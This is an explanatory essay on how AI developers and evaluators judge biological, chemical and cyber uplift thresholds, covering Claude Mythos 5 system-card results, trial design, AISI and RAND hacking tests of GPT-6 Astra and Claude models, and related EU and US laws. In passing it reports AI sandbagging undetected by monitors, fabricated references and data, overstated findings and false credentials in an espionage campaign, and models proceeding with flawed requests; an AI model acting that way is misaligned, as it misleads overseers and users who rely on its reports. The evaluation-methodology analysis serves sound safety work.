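Anthropic calls its known-weapons threshold (significant help for people with basic training) CB-1 and its novel-weapons threshold (replacing rare specialists) CB-2. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, describes how the company applied both thresholds to that model.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, although it finds it hard to be fully confident either way. On the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, the model scored 56%, compared with 22% for experts. It passed Anthropic's 80% mark on one of two long virology tasks and narrowly missed it on the other, with 77%. On a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it did not reach the lower of two levels of concern. Specialists also found its advice specific enough to save experts a good deal of time.

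None of these tests compared novices with and without the model, even though the threshold is about people with basic training. Anthropic tested the system and asked experts, then inferred the risk from a human-model team. That is a sensible way to decide to add safeguards, because a mistake would leave the company with stronger safeguards than it needs. The same evidence would be a poor basis for concluding that novices using the model pose no danger.

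Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six pairs, made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, each designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them among the world's leading experts in the relevant field, and three were generalists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist pairs had produced better and more feasible plans than any of the three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

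Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only three pairs on each side, a single stronger specialist plan would have changed the main result. Every pair also had Mythos 5, whereas the threshold requires comparing a team that has the AI but no top specialist with a similar team that has the specialist but no such AI.

System tests supported the same conclusion as the crop exercise. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with 57 skilled people on a task of predicting and designing the properties of biological sequences. The model's average score was above the participants' 75th percentile for design and above their 90th for prediction.

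Most of the evidence against catastrophic risk came from people trying to use the model for the whole task. Anthropic had five teams of three develop catastrophic scenarios on paper. Each team included a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. The model also provided significant uplift there, especially to people with more expertise.

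Expert red-teamers, who look for dangerous uses by trying them, praised the model's knowledge of the literature and its ability to connect fields. They also found that it preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, invented some references and data, and recovered badly when someone pointed out a mistake. An outside panel from Deloitte found that the model often spotted a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

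Anthropic therefore concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class specialists, though it might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. Anthropic still expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success".

The verdict therefore depended on the word "substitute". Mythos 5 could well have crossed the threshold under Anthropic's 2025 wording, which was based on substantial uplift.

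Anthropic added protections anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block requests for advanced biology research and pass them to an older model. Vetted users could apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. The company still thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting around these measures, for example by stealing the weights. Most of the trials with people fit such an attacker because they used a version without the usual training against harmful use, though that version still showed some tendency to refuse or hold back on a small share of tasks.

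### The verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but had three objections to the process.

The first was that the judgement relied heavily on the opinions of small expert panels. Only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

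They also thought Anthropic's test might not have shown the model's full ability. On the sequence task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Those tokens cost about $50 at the public price, compared with $300 to $750 for a specialist paid $150 to $250 an hour. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 support this concern. The model improved on almost every measure when the company doubled the tokens, allowed more time and supplied eight earlier attempts with their scores.

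Finally, Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although outsiders had examined other risks. The lack of one matters more for a close judgment based on expert opinion than for a test that anyone can rerun.

Some of Anthropic's biology reviewers doubted that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* assumed it was more capable, since a risk assessment should not count on a newer model being weaker.

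Anthropic seems to have published no direct reply to the reviewers, but it used more participants for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from the system card for two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other reported that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

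However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of specialists. Expertise still seemed to help, which is evidence against substitution. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. The estimate of 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, because the tasks were different.

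Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never made clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that Anthropic would recognize the model that does cross it after a series of modest improvements, each judged by feel. His complaint is fair, and Anthropic could address it by stating a threshold before the next exercise. For example, it could treat CB-2 as crossed if generalists with the model match specialists without it on feasibility and outside graders consider at least half of the generalists' plans workable.

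### Whether to test novices or experts

Novices have attracted most of the attention because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit a mass attack if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If AI raised each malicious expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it would add 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 successful attacks. Raising each malicious novice's chance by one in 15,000 would add the same number, and no trial could detect a rise that small.

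The calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to be malicious. There have been too few attacks to know whether this is true, but some of the best-known attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory. An AI may also improve a novice's skill without raising the chance of a complete attack, if the novice still cannot carry out several other steps.

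The better argument for testing experts is that they are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skills. If a company waits until untrained people succeed in a laboratory, people with partial training may already have been getting dangerous help for a year or more.

The limited evidence mostly supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more than students, though not significantly, and among the chemists testing Mythos 5, those who knew more got more from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* highlights experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on how well people grew cells, but they had deliberately recruited people with almost no such experience.

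No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a laboratory. Experts vary more than novices, so such a trial would work best if each person did two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, with half the group starting with AI. The most informative recruits might be people who have a biology degree but no experience with the technique being tested. They outnumber specialists and can act on good advice.

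A company assessing CB-1 still has to consider people with basic training, because strong results from experts do not prove that a model has crossed that threshold. For an early warning, though, partly trained people are a better choice than beginners.

### What a written plan can show

Most of the evidence about experts comes from written plans. A grader can count a plan's critical failures, which are errors serious enough to defeat it. In a trial of virology protocols, people using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Mythos 5, averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card.

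Reducing a plan's errors from seven to four makes little difference if people follow it exactly, because a single critical failure is enough to stop it, but it could matter a lot to someone who can find and correct errors. Suppose an expert notices each error 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expert's chance of catching them all rises from 21% (0.8⁷) with seven errors to 41% (0.8⁴) with four. For a novice who notices each error 20% of the time, the chance rises only from about one in 78,000 to one in 600. The reduction would therefore make the expert much more dangerous but the novice hardly more so.

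A written plan is better evidence that an attempt will fail than that it will succeed. If competent graders agree that a plan contains a fatal error, it will probably not work as written. If they find none, the plan may still fail because its author has poor technique, the equipment behaves unexpectedly or the graders missed an error. Someone who starts with a flawed plan can also succeed eventually if they can learn from failed attempts, as participants in the Active Site trial could.

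To find out how far to trust their graders, companies could ask the AI for plans for harmless procedures similar in difficulty to dangerous ones, have experts predict which plans will work, and pay a laboratory to follow each plan exactly. If the experts pass 20 plans and only five work, companies should be less alarmed by a high feasibility score for a dangerous plan. If the experts reject 20 and eight work, companies should stop treating a low score as reassurance.

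## What tests in cybersecurity have found

Cybersecurity allows a cleaner comparison between people and AI than biology does. Testers can build a harmless practice network and see whether an attack on it works, so they depend less on experts' opinions of a written plan. An AI can also carry out an entire attack alone, because every step takes place on a computer. RAND gave a set of challenges to people, half of whom had chatbots, and then gave the same challenges to an AI agent. The two tests produced nearly opposite results.

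### People with chatbots, then an agent

RAND ran the trial with human participants for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and collect a hidden piece of text as proof. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The chatbot users had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

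Aguirre and colleagues found that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The gap between 18 and 5 points fits the idea that AI helps beginners most, but the groups were small. If RAND had split its 157 participants into two equal skill levels, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people, and the 95% interval around either figure could have extended more than 20 points each way. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Those differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

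AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Novices in the Active Site biology trial also got further with AI but did not clearly finish more often.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the computing for all of them cost less than $20. People in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

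When RAND published the trial with human participants on 28 May 2026, anyone able to install Claude Code could already buy the agent that solved the challenges. A company relying on the trial alone would have badly underestimated what a novice could do that month.

The agent's success doesn't mean that it could run a long attack unaided. AISI's practice network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In results AISI reported in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, completed an average of 16 steps.

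### Why the two studies can't explain the gain

Three things changed between RAND's studies. The models were newer, an agent that runs commands replaced a chatbot that only answers, and the person went from doing the work to restarting stuck processes. The results therefore have several possible explanations. Novices might have succeeded with the 4.6 models in a chatbot, or with the 2025 models in Claude Code. The 2025 chatbots may also have given good advice that novices couldn't carry out.

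Other tests suggest that both the model and human direction can matter. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so a better model helps even when both models work as agents. SC Media described tests in which agents could no longer solve all nine challenges when they were given a range of possible targets and less guidance. Each success also typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In RAND's challenges, someone had already chosen the target, so even the agent with the simplest prompts had that human help.

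An evaluator could separate the three changes by varying each of them while holding the others fixed. Here is what such an experiment might find on one hard attack chain, with invented success rates:

| Who does the work | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot | 4% | 12% |
| Novice with an agent | 20% | 85% |
| Agent alone | 15% | 90% |

RAND's two studies correspond roughly to the top left and bottom right of this table. The table has no row for a chatbot alone because a chatbot can't attack anything until somebody acts on its answers. Measuring uplift would also require a baseline group of novices without AI.

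In this example, success rises by 86 points between RAND's two cells. If the evaluator changes the model first, then the software, then removes the person, the model adds 8 points, the software 73 and removing the person 5. If the software changes before the model, the software adds 16 points, the model 65 and removing the person 5. The figures differ because the newer model and the agent help much more together than separately. Neither order is the correct one, so there is no single figure for how much of the gain came from the model, and only the full table shows why.

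To fill the table fairly, the evaluator would randomly assign novices to one of the four kinds of AI access or to a group without AI. Every group would get the same challenges and time, with safeguards off, and the evaluator would cap the tokens for each AI. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did part of this by running seven models on the same two practice networks at several computing budgets. That design can separate the effects of a newer model and more computing, but it can't measure what a person adds.

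The evaluator should also restore the target before each run, so that a model doesn't get credit for an earlier model's work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target.

Small effects take many more participants to measure than large ones. The sample-size formula for uplift trials gives about 176 novices per group to tell 4% from 12%, while about ten per group would probably be enough to tell 20% from 85%. RAND could start with a cheap test of the agent alone, running Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in its first study, in Claude Code on the same challenges, if Anthropic still offers that model. A success would show that the newer models weren't necessary, and repeated failures would suggest that the software alone didn't produce the gain.

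### Contest teams that chose to use AI

Neither RAND study covered experienced people working with agents. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, compared such teams with others in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Its analysis included 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) gives these results:

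| Teams | Reported difference with AI |
|---|---|
| All active teams | Solve-rate ratio 3.2 times as high |
| Lower-performing teams | 12.5% slower |
| Mid-level teams on medium tasks | Advantage of up to 3.89 times |
| Top 5% | Solve-rate advantage of 1.7 times |

Among the top teams, those with AI solved 27% of challenges and those without it solved 16%. Elite teams with AI also worked about four times as fast. The company separately reports that AI-assisted teams overall completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, so the 3.2 figure does not mean that they solved three times as many challenges.

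Experienced teams seem to have gained the most speed here, whereas novices seemed to gain most in RAND's trial. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and a team that can set up an agent may be more skilled than one that can't, so it might have scored higher even without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 156 AI teams and 1,337 human-only teams registered. The analysis excluded teams that never attempted a challenge, which were 23% of the AI teams and 28% of the human-only teams.

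The breakdown by skill is even harder to interpret, because it groups teams by their contest ranking, which AI affects. If an agent lifts a weak team into the middle of the table, that team counts as mid-level, and the AI teams left at the bottom are mostly those whose agents didn't help. The slow teams at the bottom are therefore poor evidence that AI slows beginners down. The top group also had only six teams (5% of 120). An assessor who wants to know how uplift varies with skill should test people's skill before giving them the AI, as well as assigning the AI at random.

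Hack The Box's chief executive concluded that AI "does not eliminate the need for human expertise", and its president recommended training professionals to manage agents. The company has a commercial interest in both. They may still be right, but this contest could not test them because people oversaw the AI teams and no agents competed alone.

### An espionage campaign as an observed team

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on real attacks, in which the attackers chose the targets rather than working on a task set by the organiser of a contest or trial. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

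The unit being assessed here was a human-model team. The people did little of the work, but they picked the targets and decided when to go further. They also had a reason to check the results, because Claude sometimes overstated its findings or produced login details that didn't work. A test of the system alone would have missed the choice of targets, and it might have counted as failures some false reports that a person could have corrected.

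Anthropic estimated a share of work, which is different from uplift. The company had no comparison group of similar spies working without AI, so the estimate doesn't show whether the spies would have broken into fewer organisations by hand. But it suggests that AI could let the same staff run five to ten times as many campaigns, if staff time is the only limit and people do 10 to 20% of the work they once did. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues (2026) expect more autonomous agents to intensify competition between states by reducing the labour that attacks require.

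Five to ten times is probably too high for this case, since checking the AI's claims also takes time. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not necessarily the planning it did elsewhere, and any unseen human work would lower the AI's share. Still, an observed campaign, unlike any trial, shows real attackers with their own motives acting against organisations that didn't know they were part of a test.

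### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was assessing whether a model could carry out attacks in which people might do little more than set the goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

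Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another automated test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

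These are results for a system. OpenAI ran the published tests with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than in the default version that most customers get. Its summary of the rating also limits the claim to what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". "Access" could mean permission to use the less restricted version or a way into the target's network. An assessor repeating the test would need to know which OpenAI meant.

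The summary also describes Astra as working without a person "guiding each step". This is weaker than the threshold's "without human intervention", because a person could still guide some steps. The post doesn't specify how much the experts directed Astra in their assessments. If they chose which parts of the browser to examine, that evidence comes partly from a human-model team and supports the rating less directly.

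An outside evaluator found a large improvement with a clear limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested Astra on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The scores of zero at the top difficulty level don't rule out the Critical rating, which requires success against "many" hardened systems but not the hardest ones. OpenAI doesn't specify how many in its threshold, so the same scores could support a decision either way. The difficulty levels also don't consistently match how hard the models found the challenges, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

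OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors noticing. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, evaluators should demand more evidence before accepting a low score than a high one, because a high score is harder to fake.

### Zero Energy: 23 successes on one network

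AISI had meanwhile run out of difficult tests. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version later became the first to complete both of AISI's practice networks. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy was built without a deliberate weak route for the AI to find.

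AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost $50.

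The models also designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its practice networks. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the clause about planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal.

AISI was open about the test's conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail. They don't all push the result the same way:

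| Condition | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Higher than for a user of the public product |
| Automated controls, but no security team watching | Higher than against an alert company |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Higher than for an attacker starting outside |
| No internet access | Probably lower, since the models couldn't look anything up |
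| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

The setup error mainly affects which threat scenario the results apply to. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold. The results are good evidence about an attacker who has bribed an employee or bought access from another criminal, but weaker evidence about one who starts from the public internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. If the error affected all the models equally, it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

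Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The larger uncertainty is how the models would perform on other networks, because all 23 successes were against Zero Energy. They show that the models can break into that network reliably, but not what share of well-protected companies they could break into. A risk assessor would have learned more from two or three runs on each of ten networks than from 23 runs on one.

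The cost figures are more directly useful. The criminal group in the earlier threshold example had $10,000. At $168 per success, it could pay for about 59 such attacks if it had a version without safeguards, and none of its members would need to write attack code. A trial with people could still measure how well they choose targets or get around the safeguards, but it would add little to what AISI has shown about the break-in.

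### What passive targets leave out

A passive target has weaknesses and may have automatic protections, but nobody is there to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had already warned that its earlier networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Sperisen and colleagues concluded from their results that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

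Without such defenders, a system that tries everything at once can score as well as one that moves quietly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that the software behind them was fast, cheap and thorough but also noisy and easy to detect. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops it. A system that scores 100% on the passive network would then succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), or 72% of the time if the chance of an alert per step were 1%.

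But many real organisations are not much better defended than a practice network. According to the NCSC, attackers using these tools were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. A passive network may be a fair model for a threat scenario about neglected targets, such as a small clinic with old software and no security staff.

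Defenders also have AI, which can change the size of the uplift. Imagine that attackers succeed 10% of the time when neither side has AI, 40% when only the attackers have it and 15% when both do. A test against defenders without AI would show an uplift of 30 points, but the arrival of AI on both sides would raise the success rate by only 5 points. A threshold should therefore specify both the attacker's tools and the defences that the likely targets have, since an AI defender that only banks have installed does not protect a hospital.

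Defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that an attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defending AI often doesn't. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a mistaken repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve risky defensive actions. If Chismon is right, a realistic test would often set an autonomous attacking system against a defending human-model team, and the outcome could depend on how quickly the people act.

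*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers one way to start measuring this. It had AI agents attack and defend at the same time, and considered whether the defenders kept their services running. Such contests leave out the slow human approval that Chismon describes, but adding people makes the result depend on their skill, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. Testers could work in three stages. They could first log every alert that a security team would have received on a passive network, then stop any run that sets off a fixed number of alerts, and finally use human defenders only against the systems that still get through. Keeping the log takes almost no extra work, and it would have shown whether the Astra models broke into Zero Energy without setting off alerts or set off alerts that no defender was there to see.

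## What AI laws name as the regulated object

The Astra models broke into Zero Energy while running as systems, but the main AI laws in Europe and the United States place most duties concerning such dangers on the company that trained the model. Lawmakers usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. The harms these laws describe mostly come from systems or from people using them.

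| Law | Trigger | Harm described | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Over 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | Large-scale effects of the most capable models | The model's provider |
| EU AI Act, systems | The system's intended use | Harm to health, safety or rights | The system's provider and some users |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations; revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Expert-level help with weapons; AI acting unsupervised or evading control | The company that trained the model |
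| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| US order of June 2026 | A classified test of cyber skills | Attacks on computer systems | Nobody; developers may volunteer |

### Two regulated objects in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates systems and models separately. *Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many different tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The Act doesn't define "AI model", but an explanatory note says a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore says that an AI agent is typically a system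 containing a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules can apply.

The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A firm that builds a system around a model is a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or another company's. Anyone who uses a system is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

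Most duties for systems depend on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk because recruitment is among the Act's sensitive uses. The ability to break into well-defended networks doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. Providers may not be able to avoid the category by staying vague, because under draft guidance described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system sold for general use counts as high-risk if its documents don't exclude the high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

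### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below this compute threshold. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

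The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

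The compute threshold counts operations, and the definition behind it compares models with one another. Neither measures what people can do with a model. Novices may get little help in a laboratory from a model that matches the most advanced models, and a much less capable one may be good enough to break into the computers of a clinic that runs old software.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The criteria begin with the number of parameters, the training data and compute, but the European Commission's *Recital 111* also lists the number of business and end users, the level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission confirms that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

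Because tools and users vary from product to product, the Commission would have to decide which product to consider. Whichever it chose, the duties would fall on the model's provider.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection on the Act, proposes measuring reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It counts risks such as bias as systemic, and a widely used model can spread bias even if it isn't among the most capable. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

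Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, the assessment also includes the system around the model. The chapter has a rule on matching elicitation to likely misusers and expected use, and it covers autonomous capabilities and use in agents. A developer whose customers build security agents should therefore test the model with similar software. But the developer can only approximate its customers' products and can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet.

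### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission judges each case separately, but generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The Commission says the new provider then only has to document its changes and any new training data, and it expects the rule to apply only in exceptional circumstances.

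For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that it would stay far below this threshold even if it greatly improved the model's hacking skills. Case-by-case assessment might still catch such a change. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

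Because a scaffold uses no training compute, a firm could add tools, memory and a thousand parallel copies without becoming the model's provider under the one-third test. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the original developer keeps its duties when another firm builds the model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market.

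### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU uses almost the same words to define an AI *system*. Read literally, California's definition could include a scaffold, the software around the weights. But the law's training-compute threshold suggests that it means the weights, because training changes them and not the scaffold.

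The threshold is 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. If a second company does the reinforcement learning, neither appears to be covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. In the EU, the original model would exceed the 10^25 threshold, and the second company would probably be a provider too, because its training would equal 37.5% of the original compute.

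Revenue determines how much a covered developer must do, so two companies with identical models can have different duties. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California State Assembly records that amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

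By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour definitions based on compute over definitions based on uplift trials.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

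SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

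Weapons assistance involves a human-model team, but the law doesn't specify who receives the help. An assessor could try to test for "expert-level assistance" by having specialists grade the model's answers. Given the Active Site trial, though, good answers alone are weak evidence that novices could do the laboratory work.

For cyberattacks, the regulated object is a system acting largely alone, so RAND's test of an agent on hacking challenges is more relevant than its trial of people with chatbots. The wording could exclude some dangerous teams, because an attacker who checks the agent's work carefully may succeed more often and still fall outside the clause. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people made only a few critical decisions, and lawyers could argue over whether that was meaningful supervision.

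The single-incident condition also affects which losses count. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 600 ticket sellers, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 600 separate incidents.

SB 53 also has a baseline, since it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To use this exclusion, a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. This prevents companies from each treating the others' products as the normal level of risk. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out an attack.

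### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions almost word for word, including the compute threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the baseline. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Developers get 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and share the cost of running the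 scheme.

### Two US executive orders

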